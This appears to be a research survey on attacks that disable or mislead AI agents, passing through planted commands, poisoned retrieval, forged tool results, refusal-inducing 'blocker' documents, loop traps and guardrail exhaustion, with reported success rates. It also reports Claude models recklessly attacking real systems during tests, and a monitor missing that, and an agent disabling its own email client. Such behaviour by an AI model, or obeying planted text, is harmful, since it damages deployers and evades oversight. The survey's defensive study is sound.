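# Belief manipulation and capability denial as attack goals against AI agents

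## How an agent can be disabled and how it can be misled

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text) that pursues a task over several steps by reading documents, calling tools and keeping notes. Companies use agents to answer customers, sort email, write code and look after computer networks. An attacker can target an agent in two broad ways. In capability denial ("denial" for short), the attacker tries to make the agent stop, refuse, stall or become too expensive to run. In belief manipulation, the attacker tries to keep the agent working from a false or distorted belief. People tend to notice when an agent stops working, but a misled agent is harder to spot because it still produces answers at the usual speed and in the usual format.

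### The parts of an agent and the ways in

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent as software that runs a loop. The software prompts a model, processes the output (for instance, by calling a function the model has picked) and puts the result into the next prompt. According to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, an agent combines the model with external tools, external data sources, a memory and planning logic.

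Suppose an agent approves or holds software updates for a company's machines. It reads the vendor's notices and user forum posts, sends each update file to a malware scanner, and keeps notes on past decisions. Outside content can reach the agent through each of these activities.

Developers scrape much of a model's training data from the web. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains in a dataset's list of web addresses and replace their content. This could create a backdoor, where a word or phrase triggers behaviour the attacker chose. An attacker who cannot alter the training data can still use the content an agent reads while it works.

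Much of it comes in through retrieval, which means fetching documents from a collection or the web and adding them to the model's input before it answers. The update agent retrieves vendor notices and forum posts, and anyone with a forum account can write a post. Retrieval poisoning means adding documents to a collection so that the agent fetches them and is misled or blocked. *SoK* (2026), a review of agents' weak points, recommends treating web pages, uploaded files and emails as hostile by default, but not a vetted collection with access controls.

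Tools are the programs an agent calls, in this case the scanner. In tool-response spoofing, an attacker returns false data as if the scanner had produced it. An attacker can also exploit the tool's description. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, a server describes its tools in ordinary language, and the agent uses the descriptions to decide whether and how to call them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a malicious server can therefore describe a harmless tool and supply a harmful one.

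The same work gives an example of how memory can prolong an attack. An agent that handles complaints reads a poisoned attachment and stores, as a learned fact, that refunds in one category need no review. Because of that note, it then lets every later complaint in that category through without review. The update agent could similarly store a note that a certain vendor's files need no scan.

The agent's last step is to act, which here means to approve or hold. Through this action, a wrong belief affects the company's machines. The action also gives an attacker another way to influence the model, because its result (a confirmation, an error message) returns to the model as text.

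All of this content reaches the model as a single input. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to data and instructions sharing the same channel, and they compare this with the decades-old flaw that let attackers type database commands into web forms. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) adds that when text from several sources is combined, the model cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from. It can then give a forum post the same weight as a vendor notice. The model lacks provenance, a record of where a piece of information came from and what happened to it on the way.

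### One attack of each kind

Suppose the attacker floods the scanner with requests so it never answers. The agent sends the update file, waits, times out and tries again. If its rules require a scan, the update stays on hold. That may be all the attacker wants, since delaying a security fix leaves a known vulnerability unpatched. If the company has told the agent to approve updates whenever the scanner is down, the same flood lets an infected file through. So the damage from denial depends heavily on what the agent is set to do during an outage, which somebody may have chosen without thinking about attackers.

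Now suppose the scanner responds promptly but falsely reports that an infected file is clean. The agent approves the update with no timeout or logged error, and writes in its notes that the file passed. Next month it may read that note and count it in the vendor's favour.

When a scanner doesn't respond, a well-built agent can abstain, which means deliberately answering "I cannot tell" rather than giving a wrong answer or no response. A forged "clean" result gives it no reason to abstain. Testers therefore need more than one measure. The drift rate is the share of wrong verdicts among those the agent gives, excluding abstentions. If the agent sees 100 infected updates, abstains on 40, correctly holds 45 and approves 15, its drift rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%.

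The more common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, and its meaning varies between studies. In tests with WASP, a web-agent benchmark, simple planted instructions partially took over agents in up to 86% of scenarios but achieved the attacker's whole goal far less often, and either figure could be called the success rate.

### What counts as a belief

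A belief here is a proposition the agent treats as true when it answers or acts. If the update agent approves a file because the scan came back clean, "this file is clean" is one of its beliefs. The word implies nothing about consciousness. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls its use of the word "operational rather than philosophical" and defines a belief as a commitment, grounded in evidence, that a system stores, updates, queries and lets influence what it does next. The paper also proposes keeping explicit records of such commitments. An agent's world model here is its whole set of beliefs about its task and surroundings. Engineers also use "world model" for a separate component that predicts what will happen next.

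Experimenters can measure beliefs defined this way. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) compared models' answers before and after fabricated evidence was added to the input. With Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, 37.6% of the practical suggestions changed. The study also used one model to criticise the fabricated evidence and another to rewrite it. After five such rounds, the tested models' belief scores for real-world misinformation had risen by 87.3% on average. A single well-refined item could be enough to shift a model. The tested models were answering questions and had no scanner to consult, so the figures show how readily fabricated text changes a belief but don't predict how often an agent with access to other evidence would go wrong.

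### False evidence, planted commands and loss of service

Writers on agent security often run three things together. False evidence is content that the agent weighs as information and that points to a wrong conclusion. A planted command is content that gives the agent an order; planting one is instruction injection, and most of the literature calls it prompt injection. Loss of service is a result, and an attacker can bring it about by either route or by attacking the machinery directly. The update agent could meet any of these combinations:

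| What the attacker does | The agent ends up misled | The agent ends up disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Plants false evidence | A forged vendor notice vouches for an infected file | A forged notice announces a week of scanner maintenance, and the agent waits |
| Plants a command | A forum post orders the agent to leave complaints out of its summary | A forum post orders the agent to work through a long, pointless task before each verdict |
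| Interferes with a service | The attacker blocks the one feed that carries warnings, and the agent concludes there are none | The attacker floods the scanner |

Vassilev and colleagues list proofs of concept for both cells in the middle row. Researchers have planted commands that make a model write wrong summaries or hide sources, and others that send it into time-consuming loops, forbid it to use its search function, or make it return an empty reply. Vassilev and colleagues also classify poisoning a document collection as indirect prompt injection, although a poisoned document may contain a false statement and no command. Anyone comparing "prompt injection" results across papers should check whether the researchers planted a command or a false statement.

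The difference matters most for filtering, because software that looks for orders hidden in documents will miss a forged changelog that contains none. Attackers are also combining planted commands with false evidence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT in the form of a friendly office email about a restructuring. The email contained a command to send an employee's details to an outside address, and supported it with a false assurance that the assistant already had full authorisation to do so. The attack worked 50% of the time with one user request. OpenAI concludes that filtering such messages amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

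"False evidence" is a slightly loose term, because every sentence of it can be true. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), the attacker leaves the original evidence alone and adds one truthful sentence that changes how the agent connects the evidence to its conclusion. For example, a note could correctly tell the update agent that the scanner raised a false alarm over this vendor's last release, and the agent may then dismiss a correct alarm. Success rates averaged 54.9% against proprietary models and 80.0% against open-weight ones, on a best-of-ten measure, which favours the attacker. A defence that only checks whether each statement is true would accept all of these added sentences.

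### Older forms of the distinction

The traditional aims of computer security are confidentiality (keeping secrets secret), integrity (preventing tampering with data or behaviour) and availability (keeping the system usable when people need it). Denial is an attack on availability. Belief manipulation is an attack on integrity, but it does not fit the usual definition perfectly. The truthful note about the scanner leaves every file and record as its author wrote it, yet the agent is still wrong. Attack techniques also do not always correspond to a single aim. The table of attack families in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) links indirect prompt injection to several objectives.

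NIST's 2025 taxonomy keeps the three aims but replaces confidentiality with privacy, and it adds a fourth, misuse enablement, for generative AI. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and consistent access to the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system fail at its intended job and produce output that suits the attacker. A privacy compromise extracts restricted information. In misuse enablement, the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on what the system may be used for. Capability denial is close to availability breakdown. Belief manipulation is narrower than integrity violation, which also covers an agent that obeys a planted order to send spam while believing nothing false. The other two objectives fall outside both goals, since an agent can leak a customer's file while running normally and holding accurate beliefs.

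Military theorists had made a similar distinction in the 1990s. *What is Information Warfare?* (Borden, 1999) lists four attacks on an opponent's information: degrade, corrupt, deny and exploit. *Information Warfare Part 1* (Kopp, 2000) gives four strategies that partly overlap with Borden's and illustrates them with examples from air combat.

| Kopp's strategy | Nearest term in Borden | Air combat | The update agent | Goal |
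|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of information | Degrade | A stealth aircraft fades into the radar's background noise | The attacker disguises malicious code so that a working scanner finds nothing | Belief manipulation |
| Deception and mimicry | Corrupt | A jammer sends false echoes giving the wrong position | The attacker forges a "clean" result | Belief manipulation |
| Disruption and destruction | Deny | Noise blinds the radar, or a weapon burns it out | The attacker floods the scanner | Capability denial |
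| Subversion | Deny | A false signal sets off a missile's fuse too early | A planted command makes the agent erase its own notes | Either, depending on the order |

Kopp and Borden use "denial" differently. Kopp's denial of information means hiding a signal from a receiver that still works. Borden's "deny" means directly attacking the equipment, such as blinding a sensor with a laser or wrecking a computer's operating system with a virus. Borden puts concealment under "degrade", along with some jamming, which Kopp counts as disruption. Kopp stresses that a victim of jamming knows somebody is there but cannot see what they are doing, while a victim of stealth doesn't know there is anything to look for. An agent whose scanner misses disguised malware is like the victim of stealth, because it keeps working with a gap in its world model. What Kopp calls denial of information therefore belongs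 with belief manipulation. Borden's "exploit" is eavesdropping, which Kopp leaves out of the four categories because listening does not by itself change how the victim's channel works.

Both men built on Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication. Borden measures uncertainty as H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where the pᵢ are the probabilities of the possible answers, and information as the drop in H. If the update agent thinks "clean" and "infected" are equally likely, H is one bit. A scanner that never returns a result leaves H at one bit. If the agent completely trusts a forged "clean" result, H drops to zero, which counts as gaining one bit of information because H doesn't measure whether the agent's certainty is justified.

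Kopp's *Shannon, Hypergames and Information Warfare* starts from the capacity of a noisy channel. The standard formula is C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth, S the signal power and N the noise power. (Kopp omits the 1, which makes little difference when the signal is much stronger than the noise.) Stealth lowers S and jamming raises N, so both reduce C, but a perfect forgery need not change C. Monitoring whether the scanner is up and answering quickly is in effect a check on capacity, so it will pass a forged reply.

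### Google DeepMind's agent traps

*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, sorts hostile online content by the part of the agent it acts on. Content Injection Traps target perception by hiding commands in page code or image data, where people don't see them. Semantic Manipulation Traps skew reasoning through loaded wording and framing, without explicit commands. Cognitive State Traps corrupt memory and document collections. Behavioural Control Traps give explicit commands, for example to send private data to the attacker. Systemic Traps exploit interactions among many agents, and Human-in-the-Loop Traps use the agent to influence the person supervising it.

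Two of the six classes, Semantic Manipulation and Cognitive State, are mainly belief manipulation. Content Injection is a delivery method that can serve either goal. Behavioural Control mostly fits neither, since its usual aim is theft or an unauthorised action. However, the paper mentions that an agent tricked into launching sub-agents could exhaust its computing resources. Systemic Traps vary by attack. A signal that sends thousands of agents to one website at the same moment is capability denial, a crowd of fake agents pushing a false consensus is belief manipulation, and getting pricing agents to collude is neither. Human-in-the-Loop Traps serve neither goal because their target is the person.

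Some classes have stronger evidence than others. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin as writing on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper, however, calls the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes a "more theoretical attack surface" and relies on analogies from financial markets and traffic navigation for several of the traps in them.

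None of the taxonomy's six classes is devoted to denial, which appears only occasionally, as one possible use of a trap classified under something else. A team that used the taxonomy as its test plan could cover every class without learning what its update agent does when the scanner stops responding.

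## Deciding which attack goal to defend against first

A defender can rarely fund every protection at once, so it helps to estimate the loss if each attack goal were achieved. This is fairly easy for the update agent because it has only two moves (approve or hold) and one main source of evidence, the scanner. The numbers below are invented, and a company could replace them with its own.

### What a silent scanner and a forged result cost

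Suppose 90% of the updates reaching the agent are good and 10% are infected. Approving a good update gains 10 points, approving an infected one loses 200, and holding an update scores 0. With a perfect scanner, the agent approves the good updates and holds the infected ones, averaging 0.9 × 10 = 9 points per update.

If an attacker blocks the scanner's reports, the agent must treat all updates alike. Approving everything yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 points per update, and holding everything yields 0, so the agent should hold everything. Denial then reduces the company's payoff by 9 points per update.

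If the attacker instead makes the scanner report "clean" every time, and the agent trusts it, the agent approves everything and gets −11. That is 20 points below normal, more than twice the loss from silence. An attacker who could also get good updates marked as infected would do even more damage, because the agent would hold every good update and approve every infected one, for an average of −20.

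### How far to trust the scanner

Most real cases fall somewhere between a perfect scanner and one the attacker fully controls. Let q be the probability that the attacker forges a "clean" result for any given update. An agent that trusts the scanner averages 9 points when the result is genuine and −11 when it is forged:

(1 − q) × 9 + q × (−11) = 9 − 20q

Ignoring the scanner and holding everything yields 0, so the agent should trust the scanner only when 9 − 20q > 0, which means q < 0.45.

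Calculating the risk of a single update gives the same answer. If r is the chance that an update is infected, approving it is worthwhile only if 10(1 − r) exceeds 200r, so r must be below 1/21, or about 4.8%. Without a scanner, r is 10%, so the agent holds. At q = 0.45, the scanner passes 90 good updates and 4.5 infected ones out of every 100, so r for an update that passes is 4.5/94.5, or exactly 1/21.

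An agent that knows q can always take the better of 9 − 20q and 0, so on average a channel of known reliability never leaves it worse off than losing the channel. The score of −11 comes from too much trust, when the agent behaves as if q were close to 0 but it is really 1. A defender can therefore help by making forgery harder or by giving the agent a better estimate of q. Too little trust also lowers the score. With q at 0.1, the scanner adds 7 points per update, and an attacker who persuades the agent to ignore it has achieved denial without touching the scanner.

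An average error rate can be a poor guide to q, the share of infected updates that get a forged "clean", because a forged "clean" only does damage when the file is infected. An attacker who forges 5% of all results, and picks only infected files, covers half of the infected files, so q is 0.5. Trusting the scanner then loses 1 point per update, even though 95% of its results are genuine.

### When holding is not a safe default

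So far, holding has cost nothing, even when it delays a security fix. If holding any update costs 15 points, the averages change:

| Situation | Holding is free | Holding costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner works | 9 | 7.5 |
| The scanner is silent and the agent holds everything | 0 | −15 |
| The scanner is silent and the agent approves everything | −11 | −11 |
| Every result is "clean" and the agent trusts it | −11 | −11 |
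| Every result is "infected" and the agent trusts it | 0 | −15 |

When holding carries a large penalty, the agent's best response to silence is to approve everything. Denial then yields −11, the same as a scanner that always reports "clean". The argument for worrying more about false results than about silence therefore depends on having a safe default. For a company with a strict "no scan, no approval" rule, the ranking would reverse, because silence (−15) would be worse than a forged "clean" (−11).

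A forger who understood the payoffs would switch to reporting "infected" and also get −15. False results can lead an agent that trusts them to choose its worst response, while an agent that receives no results can still choose its best one if its outage rule allows it.

### Why false sources take more redundancy than silent ones

The company could buy more scanners. With five independent ones, the agent can still get a correct answer if four stop responding. If some of the five may be giving false answers, the agent has to go by the majority, and it can tolerate at most two false answers. This assumes that the question has a yes-or-no answer and that every uncompromised scanner answers correctly.

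A silent source removes one correct vote, and a false source also adds a wrong one, so it counts double. If s of n sources are silent and f are false, the majority is right as long as n > 2f + s.

Protecting the agent against false answers makes it easier to block by silencing scanners. If the agent requires three matching answers out of five, an attacker can block it by silencing three scanners. If it acts on the first answer it receives, the attacker must silence all five to block it, but may need to corrupt only one to mislead it.

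The same arithmetic appears in error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. An erasure is a symbol that the receiver knows is missing, and an error is a wrong symbol at a position the receiver doesn't know. If any two valid messages differ in at least d positions, the receiver can correct f errors and s erasures together as long as 2f + s < d. Sending one bit five times gives d = 5, which is enough to correct four erasures or two errors. A timeout counts as an erasure, but a cached "clean" from last week that arrives in place of a new result does not, because the receiver doesn't know that the new result is missing.

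Distributed systems need larger numbers because several copies of a service (replicas) must agree. The classic results, summarised in *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), are that agreement takes 2f + 1 replicas if up to f may crash, and 3f + 1 if up to f may behave arbitrarily, including maliciously. One working replica is not enough even if replicas can only crash, because a slow replica looks the same as a crashed one, and two groups that had lost contact could make conflicting decisions. Requiring a majority prevents this, since any two majorities share a member.

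A system with n replicas, up to f of them malicious, must be able to proceed after n − f replies, because the other f may never come. The missing replies might all be from honest replicas, while f of those received are false. Honest replies outnumber false ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, so the system needs at least 3f + 1 replicas. Fewer can be enough where signatures are unforgeable and delays have a known limit. An agent working to a deadline faces much the same problem. With five scanners, it can tolerate two false answers if it waits for all five replies, but only one if it has to decide without knowing whether the missing scanners are slow or dead.

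Patel and colleagues at the agent company Lyzr use the smaller number for a system in which several models vote on each step. They treat a model's wrong answer as a crash because it is "incorrect but not adversarial". They also assume that the models' errors are independent, so if each of five models is wrong 5% of the time, a majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. An attacker can break this independence with one forged vendor notice that all five models read.

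Sources that share an origin should therefore count as one. If three of the five scanners license the same detection engine, the company has only three independent sources and can tolerate one being false. An agent that counts five separate votes will give a majority to anyone who fools that engine. Forum posts that all repeat one vendor notice have the same weakness.

### Evidence from control engineering

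Control engineers have compared these two goals on machinery where they can measure the damage. They usually call falsifying readings a deception or integrity attack, and blocking readings a denial-of-service (DoS) attack.

*Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) describes attacks on a simulated chemical reactor that normally runs at 2,700 kPa and becomes unsafe above 3,000 kPa. The attacker had access to one sensor at a time. When the pressure sensor falsely reported its minimum value, the controller turned down a purge valve to build up pressure, and the real pressure passed the limit after about 20 hours. When the attacker instead blocked readings for 20 hours, the controller used the last value it had received, and the pressure never went above 2,900 kPa in 20 runs.

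Cárdenas and colleagues conclude that a plant operator should prioritise integrity defences over DoS defences. However, this finding depends on a single sensor, because false readings of the production rate or the gas composition never made the reactor unsafe. They suggest that an operator who can harden only one sensor should choose that one. The equivalent for an agent is to identify the belief behind the action that could do the most damage and protect the channel that supplies that belief.

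*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar result with real equipment, four water tanks controlled over a wireless network. A denial-of-service (DoS) attack that blocked 90% of the sensor messages caused no significant change in the water levels. In a replay attack, the attacker emptied a tank while the controller received old readings from one sensor. In a bias attack, the attacker slowly added an offset to one sensor reading and one pump signal until a tank overflowed. None of the three attacks set off an alarm. Teixeira and colleagues call missing data "trivially detectable" but warn that operators may blame a poor network.

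The tanks were running at a constant level, so an old reading was almost as good as a new one. Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues (2014), in *CPS*, consider a DoS attacker who can't forge readings, because they carry authentication codes, but can watch a fluctuating signal and block it at a peak or trough. Denying the controller new readings leaves it with a false belief about the plant. It keeps correcting for the frozen value, which can drive the plant into an unsafe state.

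Such attacks are possible because equipment often fails to mark a value as old. Krotofil and colleagues describe several ways to keep stale data in a system indefinitely, found in tests at Idaho National Laboratory and elsewhere. The most common was to hold the network connection open without sending anything, so the system never reported the sensor as offline. An update agent that reuses the last "clean" result when a scan times out would have the same fault.

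A false value also needs something to act on it before it does physical damage. Tossa, Madrigal and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Stepped Cyber-Physical Simulation of DoS, DoD, and FDI Attacks*, simulated a day on a small power grid. False figures for electricity demand caused the largest physical disturbance. Inflated voltage readings gave operators a wrong picture but left the grid itself largely unchanged, which is unsurprising since the simulation added the error after it had calculated the power flow. Blocked data left operators with stale information. (The paper uses "denial of data" for the false demand figures, although nothing is missing, so its labels need some care.)

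A defender who ranks weak points by only one attack goal may also protect the wrong point. In *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems*, Milošević, Sandberg and Johansson (2018) compared two unprotected network links in a model chemical process. One link was more urgent to fix against DoS attacks, and the other against replayed or false data. They prioritized the link that was more urgent under most of the attacks they considered.

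Detecting false data takes more work than detecting missing data. Cárdenas and colleagues predict each reading from a model of the plant and keep a running score for each sensor. At every step, the score rises by the gap between the predicted and received readings, minus a small allowance b, and it can't fall below zero. An alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold τ. An attacker who adds a constant offset can stay hidden for n steps only if the offset is at most τ/n + b. Small false readings can still get through, but they must be smaller the longer the attacker wants to stay hidden.

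Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2021), in *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Physical Watermarking*, point out that attackers try to match the statistics of their fake data to the real data. In noisy systems, checks based only on the readings then tend to miss too much. They instead add a small random signal to the control inputs and test whether the readings respond to it. This improves detection but slightly worsens control even when there is no attack. The update agent could similarly send the scanner a known infected sample from time to time. This would expose an attacker who forged "clean" for every file, but not one who forged results only for particular files.

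These checks work because a plant follows known physics. An agent that reads documents has much less to compare them with, because no equation predicts what a vendor's next notice should contain. False data sent to an agent is therefore probably harder to detect than the control results suggest.

### A false belief with no attacker

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake, rather than any attempt to deceive them, had left them connected.

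In July, Anthropic had reported three of these incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It treated them as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to think the real systems were part of the exercise. The September assessment revised that explanation. The models had seen considerable evidence that the systems were real but had tended to disregard or misinterpret it. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning.

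Some evidence for this comes from experiments with Claude Mythos 5. When separate copies of the model saw each tool output without the earlier history, they were much more likely to recognise it as coming from a real system. The researchers also edited the record of the incident to make the evidence clearer and reran the model from that point. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised the systems were real, but in most reruns it carried on.

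The false belief is only part of the explanation. Anthropic also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It regrets making strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. Mythos 5 sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, so the belief may not have determined its actions. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead significantly less often when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

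These results weaken the reassuring part of the break-even calculation. An agent is safe from a bad channel only if it lowers its trust as contrary evidence comes in, and Mythos 5 did so very late. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A company shouldn't rely on the agent, or on a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, to discover that a trusted source is wrong.

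### Integrity first or availability first

In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier argue for putting integrity first. OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act, a cycle that US Air Force colonel John Boyd described for fighter pilots, who gained an advantage by completing it faster than their opponents. Raghavan and Schneier argue that speed is irrelevant to an agent whose attacker controls what it observes, and can even hurt because it leaves less time for checking. In their view, security engineers have addressed availability through replication and decentralisation, and confidentiality through authenticated encryption, so integrity is the problem to solve now. A scanner outage ends when the flood of requests ends, but compromised information, they say, builds up in an agent's stored history, and clearing that history also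 removes context the agent needs.

This is a stronger argument about where the field needs new ideas than about what a particular company should fix first. A company with one scanner and no fallback has an availability problem however well engineers understand replication, because replication only helps those who have paid for it.

One argument for defending availability first is that denial attacks are easy to carry out. The DoS attacker in Teixeira and colleagues' experiment needed no knowledge of the tanks, while the bias attacker had to know how both the tanks and the alarm would respond. Milošević and colleagues note that simpler attacks are also more likely, and so should be included in any risk assessment. Denial can also be hard to detect, because a refusal provoked by an attacker may look like ordinary caution.

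Time pressure strengthens the case. Cárdenas and colleagues note that a control system's need for real-time data depends on how fast the physical process changes. Their reactor took about 20 hours to become unsafe, which might give staff time to notice and step in. An agent that isolates infected computers during a live attack may have only minutes, so doing nothing by default is more harmful there.

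Whether denial does more damage than forgery depends on how often each happens. In the update example, if the agent holds updates during an outage and holding carries no penalty, the company loses 9 points per affected update. It loses 20 per update under indiscriminate forgery, so outages do more damage once they affect more than about 2.2 times as many updates as forgery does. If the attacker forges results only for infected files, each forgery loses the company 200 points, and outages must affect about 22 times as many updates to do more damage. If outages affect 1 update in 20 and targeted forgeries affect 1 in 1,000, the average loss per update is 0.45 points from outages and 0.2 from forgeries, so the company should deal with outages first. If its agent currently approves everything when the scanner is down, the average loss from outages is a full point per update, and changing that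 default to "hold" would remove more than half of that loss without buying anything.

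## Attacks that stop, stall or exhaust an agent

A rule for handling outages only helps when a tool visibly fails. An attacker can also disable an agent whose tools all work by making it refuse a question it could have answered, keep running after it should have finished, or spend so much that its owner switches it off. The attacker can do all three through the documents and tool results the agent reads.

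### Making the agent refuse

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that adding one document can make a retrieval system decline to answer a chosen question. They call the document a blocker and the attack jamming. A business owner might use it to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary, or an employee might use it to hide customer complaints.

In most of the experiments, the system fetched the five documents that an embedding model (a program that scores how similar two texts are) rated closest to the question. The attacker could question the system, read its replies and edit only one document, and didn't know which models the system used. The attacker needed the exact wording of the victim's question, because the blocker opens by repeating it. This repetition, a technique borrowed from an attack that plants false answers, got the blocker into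 the top five more than 97% of the time, and the system never retrieved it for a different question.

The rest of the blocker has to make the system refuse even though the other four documents are genuine. Shafran and colleagues tried three ways of writing it. The first was a command to ignore the other documents and refuse. The second was a short passage written by GPT-4 Turbo, usually with no command. One such passage called the details of a film's location elusive, and the system then declined to name the place. The third was a trial-and-error search that starts from a meaningless string, swaps one word fragment at a time, and keeps whichever version brings the system's reply closest to a refusal. The resulting text looks like gibberish.

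The table shows the share of questions jammed when the attacker aimed for the response "I don't know". The questions came from Natural Questions, a dataset built on Wikipedia, and the system used the Contriever embedding model. A question counted as jammed only if the system had answered it before the attack.

| Model | Planted command | Passage by GPT-4 Turbo | Trial-and-error search |
|---|---|---|---|
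| Llama-2-7B | 87% | 47% | 61% |
| Llama-2-13B | 87% | 47% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 53% | 67% |
| Vicuna-7B | 77% | 28% | 45% |
| Vicuna-13B | 86% | 20% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 29% | 34% |

Commands did worse when the attacker wanted the system to refuse on the grounds that its answer would be false or misleading. They jammed 22% to 61% of the same questions, while the search jammed 35% to 67%.

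These rates are now mostly of historical interest, because the models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Even then, blockers made for these models rarely worked on larger ones, jamming at most 13% of questions on versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 and the bigger Llama 3.1 models. Running the search directly against three other targets jammed three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, one of ten on GPT-4o and three of ten on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

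Later work has tried to remove some of these weaknesses. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) exploits the similarity of safety training across models to make blockers that transfer from one to another. It also shows that testers will overstate the attack's success if they don't exclude questions the system already couldn't answer. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) aims for "soft failures", where the system replies without openly refusing but gives no useful answer. In one comparison, its attack caused soft failures more than 85% of the time on every model tested, and open refusals less than 12% of the time. A monitor that counts refusals would miss most soft failures. The tested models again included Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, so the rates may not carry over to current frontier models.

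Shafran and colleagues also report that higher safety scores went with greater vulnerability to jamming. Of the models they compared, Llama-2-7B had the best overall score on DecodingTrust, a benchmark covering toxicity, privacy and robustness, but was also the easiest to jam. This is plausibly because a model trained to decline anything that might be harmful already tends to refuse, which is what the attacker wants. However, the comparison covered only three models, and the DecodingTrust score for one of them came from a modified version. Two other safety benchmarks showed no correlation with jamming resistance. There is therefore better evidence that a good safety score doesn't protect against jamming than that it makes jamming worse.

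Some simple defences worked well against the search method. The gibberish it produces is easy to detect by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text poorly. Perplexity averaged 291 for blockers and 16 for clean documents. Rewording the question before answering it cut jamming to between 2% and 16%. Fetching ten documents instead of five helped less, lowering the rate from 66% to 51% on Llama-2-7B.

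Defences against planted commands gave mixed results. StruQ trains a model to separate instructions from data. On Mistral-7B, it reduced jamming by planted commands from 70% to 20%, but jamming by the search rose from 35% to 50%. A related method, SecAlign, reduced both to 5% or less. These figures come from only 20 questions.

### Making the agent run on

An agent's model usually decides whether the task is finished. *LoopTrap* (2026) calls attacks on this decision "termination poisoning" and lists ten strategies. One imitates a system notice requiring the agent to verify every claim before submitting. Another is an instruction to verify each claim and then verify the verification. The agent keeps working because it believes the task isn't finished. Documents that keep citing one another could keep a research agent working in the same way.

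A tool can also stall an agent through its code. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) list 13 malicious behaviours for agent tools, including responding slowly, hijacking the computer's processors and encrypting the agent's files. They used coding models to generate such tools automatically, for an average of one to three cents each with the commercial models. Existing scanners missed many of the malicious tools and wrongly flagged many harmless ones.

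Some agents are easy to exhaust because of ordinary programming faults. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentDoS, an automated tester that found 36 previously unknown resource-exhaustion flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, looked for such failures in a live setting. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break agents that had email, chat, lasting memory and command-line access. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. One of the eleven main case studies covers resources wasted through looping, and another covers denial of service. In a separate incident, an agent with no tool for deleting emails responded to a dispute over confidential information by disabling its email client. It lost its email access and may not have protected the information, because it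 did not reliably check that the information was gone.

A feature woke the agents every 30 minutes to look for work, and they could also schedule their own tasks. Both features let an agent use resources when nobody has asked it to do anything. These features also often failed during the study for reasons unrelated to any attack, which suggests that an owner could easily mistake a real attack for a bug. The study was exploratory and gives no failure rates, so it shows that these things can happen but not how often.

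A safety check can also become the bottleneck. Many agents use a guardrail, here meaning a second model (or the same model in a second role) that reviews each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, planted text that looks like an extension of the guardrail's own checklist, with more risk categories to assess and more evidence to weigh. The guardrail works through the extra items as part of its review. Six older methods, several of which try to distract a model with an unrelated puzzle, lengthened the guardrail's analysis by at most 20%, because solving puzzles is not part of that review.

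The team developed the text on one small open model and then tried it on others. The analysis grew by up to 63 times on DeepSeek-V3.2, 28 times on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 24 times on both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In the worst case in a system of several cooperating agents, one check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times the normal delay. The average for the same kind of attack was about eight times the normal delay. When several agents shared a guardrail, harmless agents waited around two minutes behind the poisoned one.

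Zhou, Wang and colleagues conclude that a more capable guardrail can make the attack worse because it follows the planted checklist more faithfully. Their results are less clear, since in a web-browsing test the same text slowed GPT-4o mini by a factor of 28 but DeepSeek-R1, a dedicated reasoning model, by a factor of only 7.

### Making the agent too expensive

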